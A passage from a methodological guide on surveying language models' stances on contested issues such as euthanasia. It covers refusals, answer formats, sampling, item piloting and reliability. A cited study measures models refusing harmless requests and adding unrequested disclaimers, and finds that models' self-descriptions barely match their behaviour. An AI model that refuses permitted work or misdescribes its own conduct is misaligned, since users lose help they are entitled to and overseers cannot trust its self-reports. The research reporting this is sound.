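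The rate also depends heavily on the topic. On questions about elections, Qwen2.5-7B gave no valid substantive answer in 91.3% of cases, even with the original wording. The sentence urging an answer ended with "You better do not refuse the answer." In the larger models, it had no effect on refusals or reduced them slightly, but it increased them on most topics in Qwen2.5-7B and Yi-1.5-6B.

These figures combine "don't know" answers with replies that had no usable label. A model may have no settled view, decline to express one, or fail to follow the format. The researcher should count these cases separately, for example by offering both "don't know" and "I decline to answer", and should always keep these options in the same place.

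A researcher who counts refusal as a separate answer needs a rule for its distance from the other answers. *Think Again!* (Kour, Nakash and colleagues, 2025) scores answers from −1 to 1 and puts refusals on a second axis, 0.5 away from neutral. This places a refusal about 1.12 from both strong agreement and strong disagreement. The 0.5 is arbitrary, but under this rule a model that alternates between refusing and strongly agreeing counts as less stable than one that alternates between refusing and answering neutrally, which seems right.

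### Option probabilities and written replies

For any set of options, researchers can read the probabilities the model assigns to the answers or have it write a reply. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, compared three methods on 206 World Values Survey questions. They read the probability of each option label, calculated the probability of each option's full text (such as "A. Strongly agree"), and collected ten written replies at a temperature of one. They also varied the prompt style, option order and option labels.

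Answers changed noticeably under all three methods, though less in larger models. The order and labels of the answer options had a clear effect even after averaging over three prompt styles. In the Llama and Qwen families, order and labels affected written replies less than label probabilities, but neither method was consistently more stable when the prompt style changed. The full-text method was the most stable overall.

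Some of that stability probably comes from the full-text method's formula, which uses perplexity. The inverse of perplexity is the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the words and symbols in the option. Suppose each option has four of these, including the letter, and the model gives the other three a probability of 1 once the letter is given. A letter probability of 0.9 then becomes 0.9^(1/4), or 0.97, and a probability of 0.1 becomes 0.56. Rescaled to add up to one, a 90–10 split becomes about 63–37. If reversing the options completely reversed the model's preference, the Jensen-Shannon distance would be 0.73 for the letters and only 0.23 for the full text.

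The formula can also favour longer options, because the uncertain letter has less weight in their average. With letter probabilities of 0.55 for a three-part option and 0.45 for a six-part one, the scores before rescaling are 0.82 and 0.88, so the less probable option gets the higher score. If the formula favoured the longer option every time, the model's answers would look consistent because of option length.

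Label probabilities have technical problems. Some models treat "A" and "A" with a space before it as different tokens, and reading the wrong one can change the top answer on more than half of the questions. Moore and colleagues point out that the probabilities of the option letters can be much smaller than the probability of a refusal.

*Survey Response Generation* (2025) compared eight ways of producing closed answers with ten open-weight models and advises against using token probabilities at all. It recommends first trying restricted generation, which lets the model write only a permitted answer. However, it judged the methods by how well they predicted human responses, and a method could do that well without giving a stable account of the model's own stance.

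A method can give stable results without being informative. Shen and colleagues note that a method that assigned equal probability to every option would always give the same result and would be useless. They therefore also compared the measured values with the models' ratings of actions in everyday situations, such as taking elderly parents into the family home. Most correlations were only 0.1 to 0.3, and no method was consistently better.

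### Reasoning before the choice

Kour and colleagues tested whether reasoning before answering makes a model's opinions steadier, using ten models and a questionnaire on 20 subjects, from free speech to surrogacy. Each model answered every question five times under three instructions: choose directly, reason first, or reconsider an earlier reasoned answer. To calculate the reliability score, they divided the average distance between pairs of replies by the length of the scale and subtracted the result from one. Random choices among the five scale points would score about 0.60.

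| Average over the ten models | Direct choice | Reasoning | Reconsidering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability over five repetitions | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Consistency across questions on a topic | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

Reliability fell with reasoning in nine of the ten models. Kour and colleagues found no consistent rise in refusals or invalid replies that could explain the drop. They suggest that the reasoning varies between replies and sometimes brings up conflicting considerations.

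The small improvement in the second row is harder to interpret. This score is one minus the standard deviation of a model's average answers on a topic, so answers near zero score well even when they fall on opposite sides. A model that answers two questions at 0.1 and −0.1 scores 0.90, higher than the 0.75 for a model that answers at 1 and 0.5. Llama-3.3-70B had the highest reliability (0.99 with a direct choice), the lowest topical consistency (0.36) and the strongest answers. The finding that newer models are less consistent may therefore partly reflect their stronger views.

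Huang found that more reasoning often reduced the effects of the answer format, while Kour and colleagues found that reasoning lowered reliability. Huang tested 2026 models at different reasoning settings, whereas Kour and colleagues prompted older models to reason. The two studies also measured different things, and reasoning can increase the variation among replies to one form while making the average less dependent on the form. A researcher who uses reasoning should therefore plan for more replies per item and still balance the forms.

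### One reply or many

Libovický gave 143 World Values Survey questions to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. He compared asking for only a score with asking for reasoning first, and using the most probable reply with sampling replies at a temperature of 0.7. The table shows the mean squared difference between the models' answers in English and Americans' average answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. For comparison, this difference ranges from 0.009 to 0.024 between Western countries and is 0.069 between Germany and Iran.

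| Model | Score only, most probable reply | Score only, sampled | Reasoning, most probable reply | Reasoning, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

Depending only on the method, Mistral's distance from Americans could look comparable to the differences between Western countries or larger than the difference between Germany and Iran. Sampling always improved the match. With sampled replies, reasoning improved it further for three of the four models but doubled EuroLLM's difference.

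Sampling has a built-in advantage on this measure because averages of varied replies, like national averages, tend to lie nearer the middle of the scale than single replies do. A model that answered at random on a ten-point scale would average 5.5, which is close to the human average on many questions. A good match therefore does not show that the sampled replies represent anyone's opinions. Mistral with reasoning and sampling had the best match, but the correlations between its answers to different questions differed from the American pattern much more than any two of the compared countries' patterns differed from each other.

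Libovický recommends reasoning with sampling, and suggests "dozens" of samples in one place and at least 100 in another. In his tests, the mean squared difference settled after about 100 samples, while Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares whole distributions, needed several hundred. One reason to take more samples is that small samples can miss rare answers. Shen and colleagues calculate that with five replies at a temperature of 0.7, an option with a 10% probability has an 81% chance of never appearing. At a temperature of one, it takes 29 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing such an option at least once.

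These numbers apply to comparisons with human populations. To measure a model's support rate on a single item, it is usually better to use many forms of the item and collect a few replies to each. Libovický also put the whole questionnaire in one conversation for each sample, so earlier answers could influence later ones. That design suits a study of how answers correlate, but not a measurement of a single item.

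### When missing answers look like stability

Suppose two forms of the euthanasia item receive the following replies.

| Form | Support | Oppose | No answer | Support among those that answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 76% | 19% | 5% | 80% |

Changing the question's wording raised the share of replies in which the model took a side from 50% to 95%. A researcher who drops the missing answers will not see this effect, because support among the remaining answers is exactly 80% on both forms. The Jensen-Shannon distance between the forms is zero when missing answers are dropped and 0.45 when "no answer" counts as a category.

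Shen and colleagues divided unusable replies equally among the options. Treating missing answers this way also hides the problem, because a model that never answers would appear perfectly consistent.

Forcing a choice hides the cases where a model would otherwise not pick an answer. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports that an instruction-tuned model replied to all 84 prompts with neutral text covering several perspectives, and points out that an agree-or-disagree item leaves no room for such a reply. If the same model were told to choose and picked "agree" every time, the item would show no sampling variance, even though the model never took a side when it was free not to.

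Restricting generation to the option labels forces a choice even without an instruction in the prompt, and so does rescaling the labels' probabilities. If A has a probability of 0.004 and B has 0.001, rescaling gives a clear 80–20 split, even though 99.5% of the probability belongs to replies that choose neither. Researchers who use these probabilities should record the total for the valid options before rescaling. Those who instruct the model to choose can also send each form of the question without that instruction and report how often the model takes a side on each.

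## Writing, testing and selecting questions

A researcher who knows why answers vary can look for the causes before the survey instead of after it. The work goes in this order:

1. State the construct, meaning what the item should measure.
2. Draft the item and list the ways a respondent could read it.
3. Have people and a model check the draft against a list of common faults.
4. Write paraphrases and reversed forms.
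5. Run a small pilot.
6. Find the largest source of variance, then revise, split or drop the item.
7. Confirm the result on new wordings and on models that played no part in the pilot.

Item C from the earlier set, about a patient who asked in advance for a lethal injection, can serve as an example. The figures for it are illustrative.

### From construct to draft

A construct is what a question is meant to measure, such as whether a model thinks a doctor may end the life of a patient who asked for this in advance and can no longer decide. This construct excludes what the law should say, what most people think, and how the model reacts to the word "euthanasia". Revising a question can make answers more consistent by changing what the question measures, and a researcher who has written down the construct can check for this.

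The first draft reads:

> A woman has a cancer that causes severe pain and will probably kill her within a month. She can no longer make decisions. Two years ago, while mentally competent, she signed a document asking for a lethal injection. The law allows doctors to act on such documents. Do you approve of her doctor giving her the injection?

Two colleagues and a model each list what the draft could mean. One colleague points out that the document might have been about a different illness. The researcher revises the draft so that the document contains a request for an injection "if she ever reached this condition".

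### Appraisal checklists

Survey researchers use checklists to find faults in a question before anyone answers it. One of the most widely used is the Question Appraisal System, or QAS-99, which has 27 yes-or-no decisions in eight steps. The reviewer decides, for example, whether the question uses vague terms, makes assumptions about the respondent, requires difficult recall or calculation, or has problems in its answer options.

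In *Survey question evaluation at scale*, Roberts, Sturgis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 apply the checklist to 118 draft questions and compared its decisions with those of an expert and of the students who wrote the questions. GPT-4 agreed with the human reviewers about as well as novices and experts agreed with each other. But it flagged fewer problems than the students, who flagged fewer than the expert. It was also notably less likely than the expert to flag questions that might attract socially desirable answers, which is a serious weakness for questions about values. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may find more problems. The students may have flagged fewer problems than the expert partly because they were lenient with their own questions.

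Models can flag too many problems as well as too few. Roberts and colleagues describe an earlier study of 262 questions in which GPT models flagged problems that a human expert had not in about 15% of cases, and missed problems the expert had found in about 5%. In another study they review, combining several runs of a model reduced false alarms. Human reviewers also tend to agree that a question has some problem but disagree about which one, so it makes sense to use at least two people and several runs of a model. It also makes sense to consider every problem that any of them raises, because a false alarm takes only a few minutes to check at this stage and a missed fault can spoil the survey.

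The QAS-99 is designed for human respondents. Demands on memory and arithmetic matter less for a model, but the reviewers need to add checks, such as whether the item depends on an unnamed country, an unstated date or an earlier question that the model never received. They object that the item about the advance request offers only "Yes" and "No", which gives a model no way to decline. The researcher adds "I decline to answer" as the last option in every form.

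### Running the pilot

The researcher writes eight wordings of the item, and colleagues who haven't seen any answers agree that they are equivalent. Each wording has four forms, because the researcher asks both versions of a flip pair ("approve" and "oppose") with "Yes" listed first and with "No" listed first. Collecting five replies to each form takes 160 requests.

Collecting more than five replies per question adds little, as the earlier calculations showed. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models each of 225 two-option scenarios (one an accidental duplicate) at least 30 times at temperature zero. The repeated replies were nearly identical, so counting all 30 as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

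In the pilot, every reply takes a side, and 90 of the 160 (0.56) support the injection. The word effect is 0.05 and the position effect is 0.075, about what chance alone would produce with 40 replies per form. Balancing the forms more carefully would therefore achieve little.

Support rates differ much more between these wordings, ranging from 0.35 to 0.80. After the correction for sampling, the wording variance is 0.030, or a standard deviation of 0.17. Replies to the same wording are also divided, and their average sampling variance is larger, at 0.21. As with the broad euthanasia question, this sampling variance could come from different readings of the question, and comparing the wordings may help show whether it does.

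The four wordings with the highest support describe the woman as someone who "can no longer make decisions", while the four with the lowest use "no longer understands what is happening to her". The second phrase suggests a patient who is awake and perhaps frightened. The draft never specified how she behaves now, and neither the reviewers nor the model had flagged the omission.

The researcher splits the item into two versions because the original leaves the patient's behaviour open. One version adds "She gives no sign of objecting." The other adds "When the doctor approaches, she pushes him away." Dropping the four wordings with low support would make the item look steadier, but it would still leave her behaviour open, and a quarter of the replies to the other four wordings oppose the injection. In a second pilot with the same eight wordings, support is 0.90 for the first version and 0.10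 for the second. For the first version, sampling variance falls to 0.09, and the differences between wordings are no larger than chance would produce. The researcher keeps both versions and reports them separately, since both fit the construct: people disagree about whether a present objection should override an earlier request.

The researcher would have dropped the item if support had varied between wordings for reasons no reviewer could explain, and adding detail had not reduced the variation. If every wording had produced the same even split, the researcher could have kept it.

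### Testing whether a revision changed the result

The split produced changes so large that they needed little checking, but smaller revisions are harder to judge. Suppose a colleague suggests shortening "gives no sign of objecting" to "does not resist". The table shows support under each wording, averaged over the four forms.

| Wording | Draft | "Gives no sign of objecting" | "Does not resist" |
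|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mean | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Support falls by 0.10 with the shorter phrase. A standard test that treats the 160 replies to each version as independent gives a p-value of about 0.01, which suggests a real effect. But most of the fall comes from wordings 1 and 2, and the other six hardly change on average.

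Helm and Priebe's test for comparing two products takes this into account. For each wording, the researcher subtracts the old support rate from the new one, then averages the differences. If the revision has no effect, the labels "old" and "new" are interchangeable, so each difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign. The researcher recalculates the average for every possible combination of signs. The p-value is the share of combinations whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

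With eight wordings, there are 256 possible combinations of positive and negative differences. Between the draft and the first revision, all eight differences are positive, and only two combinations give an average as extreme, so the p-value is 0.008. Between the two revisions, the p-value is 0.25. The pilot is therefore good evidence that the added sentence changed the answers, but little evidence that the shorter phrase would change them again under other wordings. It also does not show that the two phrases are equivalent. The researcher keeps the longer phrase and rereads wordings 1 and 2 to see how they interact with the shorter one.

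This test suits revisions because the researcher can insert the old and new text into the same eight wordings. In the product experiment, by contrast, a model had written the remarks about sneakers and boots separately. Helm and Priebe's proof that the test controls false alarms also covers a single respondent, so the test works for a model that answers as itself, without simulated shoppers. It also extends to average ratings on a scale.

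The researcher needs at least six wordings, because five cannot give an exact p-value below the usual 0.05 threshold. Adding respondents does not remove this limit, although Helm and Priebe claim that, with enough respondents, the test will detect a real difference whatever the number of wordings. Their procedure also draws sign combinations at random, which with few wordings can produce a p-value lower than the smallest possible exact p-value. Listing every combination avoids this.

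Adding a clarifying detail to a question is expected to change the average answer significantly, though the researcher still has to check that the detail doesn't steer the model. A change of layout should not affect the average. Testing for a change in the average also doesn't show whether answers have become more consistent, because a revision can reduce the variance between wordings without changing the average.

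### Confirming on new wordings and models

The researcher chose the new sentence because it did well with eight wordings and one model. Some of that success may be luck, so the item needs a test with wordings and models that the researcher didn't use in making the choice. Someone else writes eight new wordings, and the researcher tries them on the pilot model and two others.

| Model | Average support | Range across wordings |
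|---|---|---|
| Pilot model | 0.86 | 0.75–0.95 |
| New model 1 | 0.16 | 0.05–0.25 |
| New model 2 | 0.54 | 0.10–0.95 |

The researcher keeps the item in the survey. It works for the first new model, which opposes the injection under every wording, and models do not have to agree with one another for an item to be sound. For the second new model, the average of 0.54 is almost meaningless, so the researcher reports the range and looks for the cause of the variation.

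Helm and Priebe's results show why a pilot on one model is not enough. With 20 wordings and 50 simulated shoppers, their test detected a preference between sneakers and boots in every simulated study for Qwen3-14B, but in only 7% of studies for the smaller Qwen3-8B. They also report that Qwen3-8B preferred boots while a Mistral model of the same size preferred sneakers. This difference is weaker evidence, because the test detected Qwen3-8B's preference so rarely that it may not exist.

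### Selecting items by reliability tests

A researcher can start with a large set of questions and keep those that a model answers reliably, instead of repairing items one by one. This approach goes back to 2024, when Ceron, Falk and colleagues, in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, applied it to 239 policy statements from seven European countries. The statements came from voting advice applications, which show voters which parties share their views. For each statement, Ceron and colleagues prepared three paraphrases, a version negated with "not", and a version that reversed the meaning without "not". They combined these with six instructions, printed the answer labels in both orders, and collected 30 replies to each prompt.

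A statement had to pass five tests:

- The replies to one prompt had to show a clear majority. The 95% confidence interval for the share on one side had to exclude both 0.45 and 0.55, which takes about 22 of the 30 replies.
- The paraphrases had to receive the same answer as the original.
- Swapping the answer labels had to leave the answer unchanged.
- The negated version had to receive the opposite answer.
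- The opposite version also had to receive the opposite answer.

The models date from 2023 or earlier, so their pass rates are now of historical interest, but the comparison with six students is still useful. On paraphrases, the largest Llama 2 model was about as consistent as the students, with a kappa of 0.89 compared with their 0.90. On negated statements, perfect reversal gives a kappa close to −1 if answers are evenly split. The model scored −0.36 and the students −0.69. Since the students did not always reverse their answers either, some of the pairs were probably confusing or not true opposites. A statement can therefore fail because its reversal is badly written, so reviewers should check reversals as carefully as paraphrases.

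Ceron and colleagues found that selection reduced the variation between instructions in every model except GPT-3.5, and they see this as support for the method. Part of the reduction would be expected whatever the statements measure, because a nearly unanimous answer under one instruction has less room to change under another.

The main danger of selecting stable items is that they may be the easy ones. Suppose a set contains 30 easy items and 30 contested ones, and 27 of the easy items pass but only 6 of the contested ones. The share of contested items falls from 50% to 18%, so a study meant to cover contested values mostly covers matters that few people dispute. Items can also pass because developers have trained a model to give a fixed reply on a subject. That reply may show little about how the model would answer a related question that the training did not cover.

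Selection also removes questions on which a model leans only moderately to one side. A model that supports a policy in 65% of replies under every wording has a consistent lean, but it would fail the majority test more than three-quarters of the time, because 30 replies would usually include fewer than 22 on either side. The remaining questions have lopsided answers, so the model looks more decided than it is.

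Some of these effects appear in the voting-advice data. All but one of the models tended to agree with the statements they answered reliably, so Ceron and colleagues analysed agreement and disagreement separately. One mid-sized model had, on average, fewer than six reliable statements on migration and on law and order. The score for each policy area is close to zero both when a model's answers balance out and when few reliable statements remain. The set of reliable statements also differs between models, so comparing two models partly means comparing answers to different questions.

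A researcher can reduce selection bias by fixing the selection rule before the survey, choosing items with one group of models and reporting results for another. It also helps to compare the retained and rejected items by topic and by how evenly people divide on them. The safest grounds for rejecting an item are faults that reviewers can identify without seeing any answers, because rejecting a clear item for getting divided answers discards a finding.

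### Why several items beat one

Even a carefully tested item has quirks. A model might react to the cancer, the document or the woman's age, and averaging over several items reduces the influence of each quirk. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much the average gains in reliability:

> reliability of k items = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of a single item, the correlation between two equivalent items across the models in the study. With r = 0.55, five items together have a reliability of 2.75 / 3.2, or about 0.86. Two items give 0.71 and ten give 0.92, so the first few added items raise reliability the most.

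The formula applies to parallel items, which measure the same thing equally well and have independent errors. The four euthanasia items, A to D, are not parallel, because they cover different cases by design. Parallel versions of the advance-request item would keep the request, the prognosis and the patient's present behaviour the same and change only details that should not matter, such as which illness she has or the doctor's sex.

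Errors are not independent if every item runs in the same direction. Five "approve" items share any pull toward "yes", and averaging them measures that pull more reliably, along with the value itself. Didenko and colleagues summarise a study of 56 models in which Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how well a questionnaire's items agree, was between 0.85 and 0.96 when all items ran in one direction. It fell to around zero or below in questionnaires that balanced the two directions. Half the items should therefore run in the opposite direction.

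In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 psychological questionnaires to 50 models, and some items happened to appear twice. Three items from anxiety questionnaires appeared twice with identical prompts, and 70.5% of the 139 pairs of valid answers matched exactly. Another 35 items appeared in two different questionnaires with the same answer scale. They averaged each model's answers to these 35 items separately for each appearance, and the two averages had a correlation of 0.915 across the models.

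The figures 0.705 and 0.915 measure different things, so comparing them does not show that averaging raised reliability. The first is the share of cases in which a model repeated its own answer. The second is a correlation that measures how well the models kept their positions relative to one another. If every model answered "not at all" both times, all the answers would match, but the correlation could not be calculated because the models would not differ. If every model scored exactly one point higher the second time, no answers would match and the correlation would be perfect.

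The most comparable figure to the 0.915 for single answers is a correlation of 0.55 from the same 139 pairs. From that correlation, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.98 for 35 parallel items, somewhat above the observed 0.915. A gap is unsurprising because the 0.55 comes from only three items, and the 35 items covered different traits under different questionnaire instructions.

Averaging can produce a reliable score for something other than the trait a questionnaire is meant to measure. Plisiecki and colleagues found that a single component explained 47.1% of the variation in the models' questionnaire scores. They link this component partly to how readily models claim inner experiences and partly to socially desirable answering. A high correlation between averages could reflect these general habits more than the intended trait.

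A large set of items can also produce a consistent ranking of models without establishing their absolute scores. The GYROval scenarios cover every combination of seven topics, four roles for the model and eight aspects of cultural values. The models ranked similarly across roles, topics, languages and temperatures, even though scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale. However, the options always appeared in the same order, and the second option raised the score in 129 of the 141 scenarios where a word-based check could identify which option did so. A model that favours second options would score higher in every condition and keep its rank for that reason. Didenko and colleagues report that an early trial found no substantial order effect, but their records don't include the trial's sample or effect sizes.

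### Averaging and answered examples

A researcher can also average over many wordings instead of revising them. This works well when no wording is neutral, or when the aim is to estimate how a model responds to the varied phrasings that users produce. Averaging does not fix an ambiguous item. The draft about the advance request averaged 0.56, but no single wording came within 0.13 of that, because the average mixed answers based on two different interpretations of the patient. An average over several models does not measure any one model's stance, and an average over simulated personas describes simulated people.

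Another alternative is Questionnaire Modeling, from *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*. A model is given one person's survey answers and predicts that person's next answer. The answers come from up to 192 Swiss members of parliament, who each answered 60 questions. The model's bias score is the difference between its average prediction and their actual answers. The table shows the standard deviation of that score across 50 paraphrases of each new question, in percentage points.

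| Model | No examples | Random answers | Real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.3 | 16.5 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7 | 17.4 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.1 | 19.9 | 11.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 25.2 | 21.5 | 21.7 |

Random example answers improved the consistency of the smallest Llama model and GPT-3.5 about as much as real ones did, so much of the benefit for those models probably comes from showing them what kind of reply to give. Real answers helped the largest model considerably more than random ones did. But random and real answers could lead to quite different bias scores, and in some cases the direction of the bias reversed. The last example before the new question also had a strong influence. The examples therefore made answers more stable across paraphrases, but also made them depend on which examples were used. The lowest standard deviation in the study, 1.9 points, came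 from OLMo, a base model that predicted "no" for every person and every question.

Questionnaire Modeling is therefore better suited to studying how a model's predictions differ from a known population than to measuring the model's own stance.

### What to report

Readers can judge a stance only if they can see how the researcher obtained it. A report should disclose:

- the construct, and the full text of every form, including instructions, answer options, labels and their order;
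- who or what wrote the wordings, who checked them, and whether the checkers had seen any answers;
- the exact model version, the dates, the temperature and reasoning settings, the number of replies to each form, and whether each request started a new conversation;
- the support rate for each item and form, the stance and bias for each flip pair, the range across wordings, and the sampling and wording variance;
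- how often the model declined or gave no usable answer, and how often it took a side without an instruction to choose;
- every item that the researcher drafted, revised or dropped, with the reason, and the results both before and after any selection;
- which wordings and models the researcher used in the pilot and which only for confirmation;
- whether the statistical tests treat replies, wordings or items as the independent observations.

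Pilots that find no effect also belong in the report, with their sample sizes and estimated effects. Without these details, readers cannot tell whether there was no effect or the pilot was too small to detect one. The GYROval trial of option order, for example, was reported without them.

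## Whether a stable answer shows a stable position

In the last test of the advance-request item, the pilot model supported the injection in 86% of replies, and its support was at least 75% under every wording. This is good evidence about how the model answers that item. Saying that the model thinks the doctor may give the injection is a stronger claim, because it implies that the model would reach a similar verdict on a different measure of the same judgment, and that the verdict would show in the advice it gives a family or an article it drafts.

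### Stable answers that mislead

Developers can train a model to answer contested questions with a set reply, for example that people disagree and that an AI has no opinions. That reply will be very stable, but the text around it may not be neutral. Röttger and colleagues examined 100 invalid replies to the Political Compass Test. Of these, 95 included a statement that the model could not express an opinion and 22 included arguments for only one side, so at least 17 included both.

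A model's answers can also be consistent because it answers every question in the same way. Reversing the questions and reordering the options will expose most such habits, and control items help too. For example, hardly anyone would find it acceptable for a doctor to kill a patient who wants to live, so a model that rates this as highly as the other items is not responding to the content.

Answers near 0% or 100% can hide a strong sensitivity to wording, in the same way that easy dilemmas hide a tendency to answer "yes" or "no". If one wording gets 99.8% support and another gets 98.2%, a researcher who collects 20 replies to each would see unanimous support for both about two-thirds of the time. But in a new context that left the model nearly undecided, the same sensitivity could produce 73% support with the first wording and 27% with the second.

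Finally, researchers can make a question so narrow that it no longer concerns the dispute. They could add conditions to Item A until the woman has an hour to live, no drug relieves her pain, and her family and three doctors agree to the injection. A model might then support the injection every time, but most of the public argument about euthanasia concerns patients unlike her. Researchers can relax one condition at a time to see how far the support extends.

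### Reliable answers from simulated people

*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), a study of simulated survey respondents, is the clearest recent example of high reliability alongside poor validity. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used 263 Lithuanian employees' answers to 68 questions about organisational change, engagement with work and job performance. They gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees, including details such as age, education and role, and had the models answer as each person would.

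In a reliability test, 31 of the models each answered 20 times for the same 30 simulated employees. The intraclass correlation is high when the employees differ much more from one another than each one differs between repetitions. It ranged from 0.52 to 0.93, with a median of 0.87. Four models reached 0.93, and 23 of the 31 met or exceeded the published human figure of 0.78. The comparison favours the models, because a person who retakes a survey may have changed or forgotten something since the first time, while a model receives the same text each time.

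The answers failed several other checks:

- A simple classifier could tell the simulated employees from the real ones almost perfectly for every model.
- The answers of one simulated employee had a standard deviation of 0.79 scale points across items, compared with 1.19 for real employees.
- A regression fitted to the simulated answers predicted real employees' performance scores worse, on average, than simply guessing the mean.
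- In seven chains of three variables where the human data showed no indirect effect, the pooled model answers showed a significant one in four.

Two of the four most repeatable models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were among the three least similar to the human sample overall. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest, at 0.59, while the best model scored 0.81 and the real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89. The other two, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.7 Plus, were two of the only four models that matched the human data in the regression test. A researcher who knew only the reliability of 0.93 could not have predicted either result.

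Some reliability statistics were higher because the models simulated people poorly. Agreement among the items on a scale (Cronbach's alpha) was higher for the models than for people in 79% of comparisons, because the models varied their answers less and treated separate traits, such as different kinds of work performance, as nearly the same. Repeating the questionnaire in one language also didn't show how much the language affected the answers. Switching from Lithuanian to English moved the average answer to an item by 0.26 points, about five times the difference between two repetitions in the same language.

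The study tests how well models imitate employees, not what stance a model itself holds. A model could imitate Lithuanian managers poorly and still hold a steady view on euthanasia. But whether a survey tests imitation or a model's own stance, repeating a question cannot establish what the answers measure.

### Self-descriptions and behaviour

When a model answers as itself, researchers can test its answers by comparing them with its behavior. Earlier comparisons mostly used personality questionnaires for humans, so a mismatch might only have meant that human traits describe models badly. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. He gave each item to 25 models 30 times, always in a new conversation.

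A statistical analysis grouped 100 of the items into five traits, each with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93. The same grouping appeared in both halves of the data. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary user requests. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of these replies on the five traits, and three language models rated all 2,500. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

| Trait | Self-report with human ratings | Human ratings with model ratings | Reliability of human ratings |
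|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.31 |

The average correlation between self-report and human ratings was 0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noisy ratings can't explain most of this weak agreement. A measure with a reliability of 0.62 can correlate at up to about 0.78 with a nearly error-free one, and the correlation for guardedness was −0.14, far below that maximum. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

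Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 is about 71% of the maximum that the human ratings allow, although the confidence interval includes zero. But self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

Contreras also had the models choose between courses of action in short scenarios on the same subjects. The models' ranking on these scenarios was unrelated to their ranking on the direct items. He acknowledges an alternative explanation, that a rating scale may put a model into a survey-taking mode that differs from ordinary conversation. Each model also rates itself on the direct items without reference to other models, whereas a correlation compares models. Two equally cautious models might use the scale differently, which would lower the correlation even if both described themselves sincerely.

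These results show that a survey can pass the usual internal checks and still predict almost nothing outside itself. They concern habits such as caution and length, so they leave open whether answers about euthanasia or taxes predict behaviour. The choice of outside criterion also matters. Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings from language models but only 0.18 with ratings from people, so a researcher who validated the survey with model judges alone would have thought it worked.

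### Stances in writing tasks

For contested issues, the closest test of a model's behaviour is what it writes when users ask for text. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues argued for comparing survey answers with this kind of text in their 2024 study of the Political Compass Test. The models' answers changed when they could reply in open-ended text. The way the prompt forced a choice also mattered. The Llama 2 models complied with a plain instruction to pick an option, but mostly stopped complying when the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose their job. The researchers recommended testing models on tasks that resemble real use and limiting claims to the setting tested, and later work has followed this advice.

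In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) started from 1.77 million prompts that people had sent to chat assistants. They extracted 3,916 writing requests, such as "write a blog about", and 212 political issues. They combined every request with every issue, in neutral, positive and negative versions, to make about 2.5 million prompts. For the experiments, they used 1,000 of the requests and collected five replies to each prompt from eight models. Llama 3.1 70B classified each reply on a five-point scale from wholly favourable to wholly unfavourable, with a separate category for refusals.

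When the prompt named an issue neutrally, every model gave replies of the same class at least half the time on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 of the 212 issues, leaning to one side on 111 and staying mostly neutral on 69. The models were also very similar to one another. Stable tendencies therefore appear even without survey questions, which is evidence against the idea that multiple-choice formats create all the apparent stances.

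A forced choice can also make a stance look stronger than it is. On the ethics of the death penalty, the share of favourable texts minus the share of unfavourable ones was about −0.5 for the largest model from each of the four families. A model that wrote critically half the time and neutrally the other half would get this score. If a forced choice turned all its neutral cases into opposition, the same model would appear unanimously opposed. On the ethics of abortion, GPT-4o-mini almost always wrote neutral text. The phrase "the ethics of" can't explain why the texts leaned on one issue and not the other, since it appears in both, though it may invite a balanced essay.

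Wording also affects results on open-ended tasks. *Templated or fully Synthetic?* (2026) extended IssueBench to other tasks and found that prompts written entirely by a language model gave more accurate estimates of stance than templated prompts. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, compared two languages on US and Chinese issues and concluded that researchers need to measure political bias separately for each language and context.

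### Requests to argue opposite sides

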